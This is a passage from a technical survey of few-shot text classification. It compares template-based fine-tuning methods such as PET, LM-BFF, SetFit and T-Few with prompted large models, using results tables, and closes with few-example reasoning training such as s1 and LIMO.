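| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With 10 examples, standard fine-tuning does no better than guessing on any of the four tasks. On the three topic and rating tasks, PET's lead is largest with 10 examples and shrinks to almost nothing by 1,000. On MNLI, 10 examples are too few even with templates, and PET's lead peaks at around 27 points with 100. On AG's News, iPET reaches 87.5% accuracy with no labelled examples, slightly more than standard fine-tuning reaches with 1,000.

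PET has two advantages over standard fine-tuning, the templates and the unlabelled text, and the templates seem to account for most of the gain. With 10 examples on Yelp, accuracy ranged from 39.6% with the worst single template to 52.4% with the best. All the copies voting together reached 51.7%, close to the best template without anyone having to know which one that was. Training the final classifier on soft labels raised accuracy to 52.9%. Even the vote had some help from unlabelled text through the gap-filling loss, which Schick and Schütze found extremely valuable with 10 examples and less so with more. They also gave RoBERTa extra pretraining on unlabelled Yelp reviews before standard fine-tuning, which raised its accuracy but still left it clearly behind PET.

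### Searching for the template by machine

Gao and colleagues dropped the unlabelled text and tried to automate the choice of template. Their method, LM-BFF, searches separately for label words and template wording, using only the few-shot training and validation sets.

The search for label words starts from a fixed template. For each class, the program puts the training examples into the template and lists the 100 words that have the highest probability in the gap before the model is fine-tuned. This gives 10,000 combinations for two classes and a million for three. The program tests every combination on the training examples, still without fine-tuning, and keeps the 100 most accurate. It then fine-tunes the model once with each of these and chooses the combination with the best score on the validation set.

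To find the template's wording, the program keeps the label words fixed and uses a second model, T5, which Google trained to fill in missing stretches of text. T5 receives a training review followed by its label word, with a blank on either side of the word, and generates wording for the blanks that is probable across all the training examples at once. The program collects a large set of candidates, fine-tunes RoBERTa with each, and again uses the validation set to choose. For film reviews, it produced "A ___ one." and "All in all ___.", where the label word fills the gap.

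Some of the label words found by automatic search were odd. One of the best sets for SNLI was "Hi" for a sentence that follows, "Watch" for neutral and "Worse" for a contradiction. The automatic templates were about as good as the ones Gao and colleagues wrote by hand, scoring 92.3% against 92.7% on SST-2 and 77.1% against 77.2% on SNLI. They did better where good wording is hard to think of. On TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the automatic template scored 88.2% and the handwritten one 84.8%. Searching for label words gave less consistent results than searching for template wording.

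The next table shows scores for RoBERTa-large with the handwritten templates and 16 training examples per class, averaged over five random draws of the data. The first column of scores is for the model with the template before any training, and the last is for standard fine-tuning on the full training set, which has about 549,000 examples for SNLI. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for MRPC (F1) and CoLA (a correlation on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100).

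| Task | Template, untrained | Standard fine-tuning | Template-based fine-tuning | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 51.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 51.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
| TREC (question type) | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
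| MRPC (paraphrases) | 61.9 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 2.0 | 33.9 | 9.3 | 62.6 |

On film reviews, template-based fine-tuning closes most of the gap to full training, and on SNLI it closes about two thirds. On Subj it makes no difference, and on TREC and MRPC the handwritten template is slightly worse than none. The gains tend to be large where the model already does better than chance before fine-tuning, as one would expect if the template works by giving access to what the model learned in pretraining. On RTE, however, the model starts at chance with the template and still gains nearly 15 points.

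The template makes performance much worse on CoLA, where the task is to say whether a sentence is grammatical. The template is "This is ___." and the label words are "correct" and "incorrect". Gao and colleagues suggest that ungrammatical sentences are too unlike the text RoBERTa was trained on. They didn't test this, and it is equally possible that pretraining offers little to build on because people rarely follow a sentence with a remark on its grammar. The scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points for standard fine-tuning across the five draws.

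The benefit of a template depends on the pretrained model as well as the task. On SNLI, a template raised BERT-large's accuracy by 8 points, from 51.4% to 59.2%, and RoBERTa-large's by 29 points. The two models scored similarly under standard fine-tuning with a classification head, so the difference between them appeared only with the template.

LM-BFF did only slightly worse for leaving out the unlabelled text. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own version of PET on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, using 16 labelled examples per class. With 64 unlabelled examples per class, PET was barely better than LM-BFF, and on some tasks it was worse. With up to 10,000 per class, it gained 0.9 points on average. Another method masks some words of each unlabelled text and trains the model to give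 the same answer as it did before the masking. This gained about 2 points with only 64 unlabelled examples per class. Unlabelled text seems to help a model that already has a template, though far less than the template itself does.

### Do the label words matter?

When a template replaces a head, the weights that score the classes start at meaningful values, and the list of numbers **h** comes from the gap, where pretraining has trained the network to gather whatever helps to predict the missing word. Gao and colleagues separated these two effects by changing the label words on SST-2, using the template "It was ___." and 16 examples per class.

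| Positive / negative | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 3.8 |

With "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative, the model has to unlearn what it knows. Since it starts at 83.6% with the words the right way round, it would start at about 16% with them swapped, and 32 examples are enough to bring it up to 83.2%. That is 9.5 points below the normal arrangement and within the noise of standard fine-tuning. (Gao and colleagues could not explain why RoBERTa finds cats more positive than dogs.)

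"Cat" and "dog" have no obvious connection with films, so their weights should be little better than random ones, but the model scores 10 points more with them than with a new head. On this task, much of the advantage must come from the gap and the wording around it. The network probably already represents the reviewer's opinion at the gap after "It was", so almost any pair of words can be used to read it off.

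Meaningful words matter much more on harder tasks. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) fine-tuned ALBERT on RTE. With 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" as label words than with those words swapped. Unrelated words such as "cat" and "dog" also did much worse, and with many such pairs the model struggled to reach 60% even with 64 examples. The model learned more slowly even with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", which suggests that the label words have to be the ones people would normally use there.

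Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the value of a template in training examples. They trained RoBERTa-large with a head and with a template in nearly 1,900 runs, using from 10 examples up to the full training set. For each level of accuracy that both methods reached, they calculated how many more examples the head needed, then averaged these differences. They repeated the comparison with random first names as label words.

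| Task | Advantage of a template over a new head, in examples | Advantage with first names as label words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 |
| CB | 90 | 12 |
| WiC | −424 | −70 |

On most tasks a template is worth hundreds of examples, but these figures are averages over all data sizes, so the one for MNLI does not mean that a template with 32 examples does as well as a head with 3,538. On WiC, the word-sense task on which GPT-3 also failed, models do better without a template. Using first names as label words removed nearly all of the template's advantage, or more than all of it, on CB and RTE, which have small training sets. It removed almost none on MNLI, because the model has enough examples there to learn that "Mary" means contradiction. With a few dozen examples, then, label words are worth choosing carefully, at least for tasks that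 involve comparing two sentences.

### Does the wording matter?

PET is based on the idea that a template conveys the task to the model, as an instruction would to a person. Webson and Pavlick tested this by writing more than 30 templates for RTE. A sensible one puts "Are we justified in saying that" between the two sentences. An irrelevant one puts a remark about boiling bonito flakes there. Others are misleading and contain a question about a different task, such as whether the text is sports news.

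Models learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the sensible ones, at every number of examples from 4 to 256. Each model did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but the kind varied by model. Models generally did much worse with templates that had no wording. However, once ALBERT had 32 examples, it learned nearly as fast with a wordless template as with a sensible one if the gap came between the two sentences.

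These results do not fit the idea that a template works as an instruction, because a person given a note about fish stock would do worse than one given directions. Webson and Pavlick used only four random draws of examples, and their runs with 32 examples had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so they could have missed a modest benefit from good wording. Their argument relies on how small the differences were. Le Scao and Rush reached a similar conclusion. When they compared several reasonable wordings for each task, the differences were usually smaller than those between repeated runs with the same wording. The main exception was BoolQ with few examples, where one wording was clearly better.

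A template with no wording can give about three quarters of the benefit of a full one. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight tasks with 16 training examples per class, using "null prompts" that consist of only the input and a gap, with the usual label words. Averaged over the eight tasks, RoBERTa scored 61.3 with a new head, 69.9 with a null prompt and 72.1 with templates from earlier work. For ALBERT the averages were 58.1, 70.0 and 74.2. Even a null prompt with random label words, which involves no human choice, was significantly better than a new head on three of the eight tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT.

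On some tasks the wording is essential, though the averages don't show it. On RTE, RoBERTa scored 68.8% with a template, 54.6% with a null prompt and 54.5% with a head. ALBERT's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73.5% to 53.7% without the wording, again no better than with a head. The position of the gap also has a large effect. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues scored 77.2% with "? ___ ," between the two sentences, 65.8% with the gap at the end, and 62.9% with the order of the sentences reversed. A person might write "A man is asleep? No, a man is running", but would be less likely to put the "no" after both sentences.

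Earlier papers may also overstate how well handwritten templates work. Logan and colleagues point out that nobody has reported how Schick and Schütze arrived at theirs, and that large validation sets may have been used. When Logan and colleagues wrote one template per task by intuition, the results were noticeably worse, and often worse than those from null prompts.

The template can also be learned during training. *Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) filled the template and the label positions with unused entries from the model's vocabulary and trained these along with the rest of the model, so the resulting template is not readable text. With 16 examples per class, the method scored 93.5% on SST-2, against 92.3% for LM-BFF's automatic templates, but it did slightly worse than LM-BFF on Subj and TREC. It helped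 more on tasks such as naming the relation between two people or places, where a class like "country of birth" has no single word. On one such dataset it scored 67.2, compared with 62.0 for LM-BFF and 43.8 for standard fine-tuning.

### Learning from 32 examples without a template

Much of a template's value comes from avoiding the random head, so another method that avoids it might work as well. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) proposed SetFit, which uses neither a template nor label words. It starts from a sentence transformer, a model trained further to produce similar lists of numbers for sentences with similar meanings.

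SetFit first pairs up the labelled sentences, and a pair is positive if both come from the same class and negative otherwise. Sixteen sentences give 120 possible pairs, so a small set provides more training examples than the sentences alone would. Fine-tuning then moves the lists of numbers that represent two sentences closer together if the pair is positive and further apart if it is negative. Finally, an ordinary logistic regression learns to predict the class from these lists. This classifier is a new head, but the classes are already well separated by the time it is trained.

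With 8 examples per class, a SetFit model of 110 million parameters averaged 62.3 over five datasets, compared with 58.3 for ADAPET, an improved version of PET that used ALBERT, and 43.0 for standard fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. With 64 per class, the averages were 75.3, 73.8 and 69.7. ADAPET beat SetFit by 2 to 6 points on both sentiment datasets, with 8 examples per class and with 64. SetFit's largest lead over ADAPET was on Amazon reviews, where it scored 40.3 against 19.4 with 8 examples per class. A template therefore still seems the better choice where the classes have natural names like "great" and "terrible". SetFit starts from a model that has already learned to compare sentences, which partly explains its lead over standard fine-tuning.

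The new head is still an obstacle, particularly with many classes. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares SetFit to LoRA fine-tuning with a new head on two datasets, which have 77 and 150 classes. LoRA did worse at every number of examples tested, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training such a large head from scratch.

With more data the obstacle disappears, and a new head can even help. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning caught up with their full method at around 256 examples per class. Sood and Savelka (2026, *Punching Above Their Weight*) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice tasks with between 1,100 and 40,000 training examples. In the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, adding a new head to score each candidate answer worked better than training the model to produce the correct answer's letter, by 2 to 3 points.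 In larger models there was no significant difference. The comparison is a little unfair to label words, because the letter "C" means nothing by itself and the head also had the benefit of scoring each answer separately.

Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, found the opposite for a masked model. They instruction-tuned ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, on 20 million examples with single-token answers, so that it learned to answer by filling the gap. Fine-tuning it for particular tasks then matched or beat fine-tuning with a classification head, and the gains were largest on tasks with finer distinctions between classes. RoBERTa-large did noticeably worse after the same treatment, which they attribute mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied pretraining text.

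## Can a small fine-tuned model match a much larger frozen one?

ALBERT, with 223 million parameters, matched GPT-3 on SuperGLUE when both had 32 labelled examples per task. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 its examples as demonstrations. Schick and Schütze used theirs to train ALBERT with PET, which fine-tunes several copies of a model with different templates, then trains a final classifier on text the copies have labelled. The table below gives the test scores for both, for iPET, an iterative variant of PET, and for T5, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full training sets. Where SuperGLUE has two measures for a task, the table gives their mean.

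| Task | GPT-3 | ALBERT with PET | ALBERT with iPET | T5, full training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CB (sentence pairs) | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC (word senses) | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
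| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD (gaps in news statements) | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Average | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 89.3 |

PET's lead of 2.2 points comes entirely from CB and WSC. On the other six tasks the two models have the same average, 71.7. Both score far below T5, which trained on thousands of examples for most tasks. The result is still striking for a model of ALBERT's size, because the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scores 18 points lower than ALBERT with PET on the development set.

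### What ALBERT's result depended on

PET used unlabelled examples from each task, which GPT-3 did not. Schick and Schütze took up to 20,000 texts per task from the original training sets, removed the labels and had the fine-tuned copies of ALBERT relabel them to train a final classifier. To measure how much this mattered, they skipped the final classifier and let the copies vote on each test question. On CB, RTE and MultiRC the vote averaged 68.0, compared with 66.6 for the final classifier and 65.4 for GPT-3, so ALBERT did not need the unlabelled examples to reach GPT-3's level on these tasks. The vote was not clearly better than the classifier, because its whole advantage came from one of CB's two measures and it was 3.4 points worse on RTE.

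Without unlabelled text, PET also needs more parameters, because it predicts by a vote among all the copies of the small model it trains. It trains three copies per template, and BoolQ has six templates, so the vote uses 18 copies with about 4 billion parameters in total, which is still about 1/44 the size of GPT-3.

Using several templates helped too. When Schick and Schütze replaced their own templates with the single one that Brown and colleagues had used for each task, ALBERT's average fell from 66.6 to 63.1, below GPT-3's. Brown and colleagues' templates were better on RTE and much worse on MultiRC. Combining both sets raised the average to 68.3. The choice of training examples had an effect of similar size. Across three draws of 32 examples, the average for the voting copies ranged from 63.2 to 68.0, a range that includes GPT-3's score.

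The choice of pretrained model mattered most. With templates that suit all three models, the average on the three tasks was 71.8 for ALBERT, 63.7 for RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) and 52.0 for GPT-2 (345 million). RoBERTa beat the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which averages 54.6, but GPT-2 did not. On RTE, GPT-2 did no better than guessing. Like GPT-3, GPT-2 reads only from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had suggested as the reason for GPT-3's failure on WiC. GPT-2 was also trained on different text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

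Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT because it was the best masked model on SuperGLUE with the full training sets. Someone with a new task and only 32 examples would not know which small model to pick, and a poor choice could lower the score by 20 points.

### T-Few

Liu and colleagues developed T-Few, a recipe that uses a larger model and no unlabelled text. It starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that Sanh and colleagues had fine-tuned on a mixture of labelled datasets, with examples phrased using templates. T-Few leaves T0's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added vectors using a method called (IA)³.

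The vectors rescale the model's activations. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets the attention weight, and the head's output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. (IA)³ adds two vectors, **l**ₖ and **l**ᵥ:

softmax(**Q**(**l**ₖ ⊙ **K**ᵀ) / √*d*) (**l**ᵥ ⊙ **V**)

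**Q**, **K** and **V** hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the number of entries in each key, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry of 2 in **l**ᵥ doubles one feature of every value, and an entry of 0 removes it. A third vector rescales the activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. All entries of the three vectors start at 1, so before training the model gives the same answers as T0.

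The vectors contain about a million numbers, roughly 0.01% of the model's size. After training, a program can multiply them into the existing weights, so predictions for a single task take no more computation than T0's. Liu and colleagues compared (IA)³ with nine other parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, on the 3-billion-parameter T0, and only (IA)³ beat fine-tuning all the weights.

T-Few also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes wrong answers, since the ordinary loss raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of wrong ones. The penalty is −log(1 − *p*) for each token of each wrong answer, where *p* is the token's probability. It is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.11 when *p* is 0.1.

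Another term in T-Few's loss corrects for answer length. Suppose the right answer has five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and a wrong one has two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, and the wrong one 0.4², or 0.16, so the wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter. T-Few averages each answer's log-probabilities over its tokens, which amounts to comparing 0.6 with 0.4, and the loss from this term is −ln(0.6/(0.6 + 0.4)), or 0.51. On the 3-billion-parameter T0, adding this term raised accuracy from 60.7% to 62.7%, and also adding the penalty on wrong answers raised it to 63.3%.

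Liu and colleagues tested T-Few on nine datasets that Sanh and colleagues had left out of T0's training. They used 20 to 70 labelled examples per dataset and the same settings for all nine.

| Method | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 72.4 |
| T0, zero-shot | 11 billion | 66.9 |
| T5 before multitask training, few-shot prompting | 11 billion | 49.6 |
| GPT-3, few-shot prompting | 13 billion | 60.3 |
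| GPT-3, few-shot prompting | 175 billion | 66.6 |

T-Few beats GPT-3 by nearly six points with a sixteenth of the parameters. But multitask training on many labelled datasets had already brought T0, the model that T-Few fine-tunes, level with GPT-3 before it saw any examples of the new task. The few examples therefore account only for T-Few's lead, and "few-shot" describes only the last stage of its training. The prompted T5 gives an idea of how much the multitask training helped, at least for a user who does not fine-tune.

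The RAFT benchmark is a stricter test because it has 11 practical classification tasks with only 50 labelled examples each, no validation set and secret test labels, so nobody can adjust the settings by checking the answers. Three fine-tuned models of very different sizes all beat GPT-3, which scored 62.7%. T-Few scored 75.8%, PET 69.6% and SetFit 66.9%. Human annotators scored 73.5%.

### Examples or parameters

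Classification tasks like those in RAFT suit small models because the input contains most of the information needed to answer. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested how well small models do on other kinds of task too. They fine-tuned T5 models with 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using 32 to 2,048 examples, in 7,680 training runs. The models had no earlier training on labelled data. The following table compares the 800-million-parameter T5 with GPT-3, which was given at most 64 demonstrations.

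| Model and examples | RTE | BoolQ | SQuAD 2 | DROP | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 32 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| T5, 128 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| T5, 512 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| T5, 2,048 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 37.7 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, up to 64 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

With 32 examples, T5 scores below GPT-3 on all six tasks, so ALBERT's parity with GPT-3 at 32 examples does not extend to small models in general. With 128 examples, T5 catches up on RTE and almost catches up on BoolQ. On SQuAD 2 and DROP, where the answer comes from a passage in the input, T5 overtakes GPT-3 with 512 examples on SQuAD 2 and 2,048 on DROP. On the factual questions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, T5 hardly improves with more examples, staying near 12% on TriviaQA while GPT-3 scores 71%.

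Kirstain and colleagues put a number on the trade-off with a linear regression for each task. They numbered the four model sizes and the four dataset sizes from 1 to 4, so each step means roughly three to four times as many parameters or four times as many examples, and fitted

score = *a* × (size step) + *b* × (data step) + constant

The share |*a*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|) measures how much of the improvement comes from parameters. It is between 0.4 and 0.7 for most tasks, so quadrupling the number of examples helps about as much as quadrupling the number of parameters. For factual questions, it is at least 0.9.

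The datasets differ in many ways besides the kind of answer, so Kirstain and colleagues also put one set of questions into different formats. On questions from Natural Questions, going from 32 to 2,048 examples raised the 800-million-parameter model's F1 score from 64.6 to 79.4 when it was given the relevant passage, and from 55.2 to 70.3 when it was given a list of possible answers. With the question alone, the score rose only from 9.6 to 11.8. Likewise, when they removed the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets, the models gained almost nothing from more examples.

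Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples can teach a model a strategy but not new facts. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Micronesia?" with the options Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir. A model can learn to rule out the famous capitals and guess between the other two. To know the answer from the question alone, it needs to have learned the fact in pretraining, because fine-tuning on other questions won't teach it. Putting the relevant text in the input, for example by running a search first, therefore makes it possible for a small model to catch up with a larger one.

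### How many labels it takes

The break-even point is the number of labels a user would need to collect for a fine-tuned model to overtake a prompted one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured it on eight datasets. They fine-tuned the smaller "base" versions of BERT and RoBERTa on anything from 10 labels to the full dataset, and compared them with frozen models such as GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion). The table gives the points at which the best fine-tuned model overtakes the best prompted one on average.

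| Dataset | Classes | Labels to overtake zero-shot prompting | Labels to overtake few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| SNIPS (requests to an assistant) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
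| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 | 50 |

Pecher and colleagues report that a small fine-tuned model needs about 100 labels on average to beat a larger prompted one. Beating the best prompted model takes more. On half of the datasets, fine-tuning needs at least 350 labels to beat that model with zero-shot prompting and at least 375 to beat it with few-shot prompting. The average is lower, probably because it pools all the models, including the weaker ones.

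Results vary from run to run for both the small models and the prompted ones. Pecher and colleagues therefore also calculated a cautious break-even point, where the small model's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the large model's average plus one standard deviation. Reaching this point typically took two to three times as many labels. The small models never reached it against few-shot prompting on CoLA, BoolQ and SNIPS, even with the full training set.

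Every model received the same prompt wording, which was developed on Mistral-7B, so some of the others might have done better with a prompt of their own. That would raise the break-even points. Larger frozen models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, and the 7-billion-parameter models did much better when fine-tuned with LoRA. With only 10 labels, the fine-tuned models came close to the accuracy they reached with the full dataset.

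Newer results suggest that a stronger frozen model also raises the break-even point. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option the user lists instead of generating text. They compared zero-shot Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, a masked model of about 435 million parameters, and with Qwen3.5-4B, which they fine-tuned using LoRA on a compressed copy. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, however rare.

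| Dataset | Classes | Jev's score | Labels DeBERTa needs | Labels Qwen3.5-4B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (question types) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 97.8 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

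The ranges are wide because Iqbal and colleagues trained on only a few amounts of data, and a model counts as ahead only when the confidence interval for its lead excludes zero. Simple interpolation gives DeBERTa a break-even point of 765 labels on TREC-6. On the same dataset, Pecher and colleagues' small models needed 30 labels to overtake the best zero-shot model. The studies used different fine-tuned models and prepared the data differently, but the most likely reason for most of the increase is a better frozen model.

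In Pecher and colleagues' study, a small model needs the fewest labels to catch up with the frozen model on datasets with many classes, while in Iqbal and colleagues' study it needs more labels as the number of classes grows. In the newer study, 100 labels leave 50 of CLINC150's 150 classes without an example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. In both studies, a small model catches up sooner where the frozen model does badly. On hate speech and financial sentiment, Jev has trouble with the boundaries that the annotators drew. About 60% of the financial sentences count as neutral, but Jev gives that class an average probability of only 41%. A few hundred labels are enough to teach a small model this convention.

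Iqbal and colleagues chose the training settings using 500 to 3,000 extra labelled examples, so a model described as trained on 100 labels actually relied on many more. When they chose the settings within the label budget, Qwen3.5-4B no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150, where its lead had been only 0.4 points.

### Small models against GPT-4, GPT-5 and their successors

With very few labels, whether a small fine-tuned model can match a much larger frozen one depends on the task. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared zero-shot GPT-4 with a multilingual sentence transformer fine-tuned on 10 examples per class, using four tasks in eight languages. The small model was more than 5% better at sorting Bible verses and at recognising the general subject of a request to a voice assistant, and about equal at sorting requests into 60 specific kinds. GPT-4 was better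 at classifying the sentiment of tweets, where it also beat a classifier trained on the full dataset.

Small fine-tuned models do not always win, even with large training sets. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot models with versions of the masked model XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on, for example, 13,000 sentences for sentiment. Over 14 test sets, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3, GPT-4o 2.4, the fine-tuned models 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.5. The frozen models matched or beat the small ones on sentiment, but most of them did worse at classifying topics and text genres, where the categories follow detailed guidelines.

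Larger frozen models are not consistently better at text classification. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) compared frozen models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters with models trained on 10,000 to 11,000 labelled examples. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, a LoRA-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 93.3%. Zero-shot Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.0%, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored 84.8%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 87.0%. Naive Bayes, a much older method based on how often each word occurs in each class, scored 89.1%.

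Product reviews gave the opposite result. All the large models scored about 98% at judging whether an Amazon review is positive, slightly above the tuned Qwen3-8B (97.2%) and well above Naive Bayes (88.2%). The reviews have been public for years and may have been in the large models' training text. On a sentiment task less likely to have been in that text, Naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the zero-shot model 73.0%. Sada and colleagues tested the large models on only 500 texts per dataset, so differences of one or two points mean little.

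The conditions of a comparison can also favour the small models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that tuned models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction, the task of naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text. The large models received no demonstrations, and a limit of 64 output tokens left them no room to reason before answering. The result applies to cheap, immediate answers and doesn't show how the small models compare with large ones that reason first.

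### Reasoning from a few examples

Recent attempts to improve reasoning from few examples start from larger models. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. They built the set as follows:

1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
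2. They removed faulty examples and every question that Qwen2.5 could already answer, in either its 7-billion or its 32-billion-parameter version.
3. They sampled 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. It raised the model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 right answers to 15. Muennighoff and colleagues then made the model reason for longer by replacing its stop marker with the word "Wait", after which it went on to check its work. This added two right answers, for a score of 56.7%.

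That was ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (44.6%) but behind the full o1 (74.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (79.8%). A model of the same size trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72.6%. So the thousand examples were enough to beat one leading frozen model of the time on mathematics, but more data still helped.

The choice of examples made a large difference. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only by length or variety, gave results about 30% worse on AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Whether the solutions were correct mattered less, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 to be right. Selecting the examples took far more work than training, because two models had to attempt tens of thousands of questions and Gemini had to solve them.

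Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier fine-tuning with about a hundred times as many examples had reached 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues propose that the model had already learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining, and that a few detailed solutions show it how to use it at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1, that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights.

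Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that reached the right answer more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained heavily on mathematical text. Training on a single problem raised its accuracy on 500 MATH questions from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on about 1,200 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works even better.

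One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so these gains must come mostly from abilities it already had. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer in a form that the checker accepts. Training on one example also takes a lot of computation, because the model learns from thousands of its own attempts at the problem.

The s1 results on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, fit Kirstain and colleagues' distinction between strategies and facts. The thousand examples and the extra thinking raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME by 30 points, but on GPQA only from 49.0% to 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. Contest mathematics mostly requires school knowledge and a long chain of steps, while a question about organic chemistry may depend on a fact that the smaller model never stored.

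## At equal size, does fine-tuning beat prompting?

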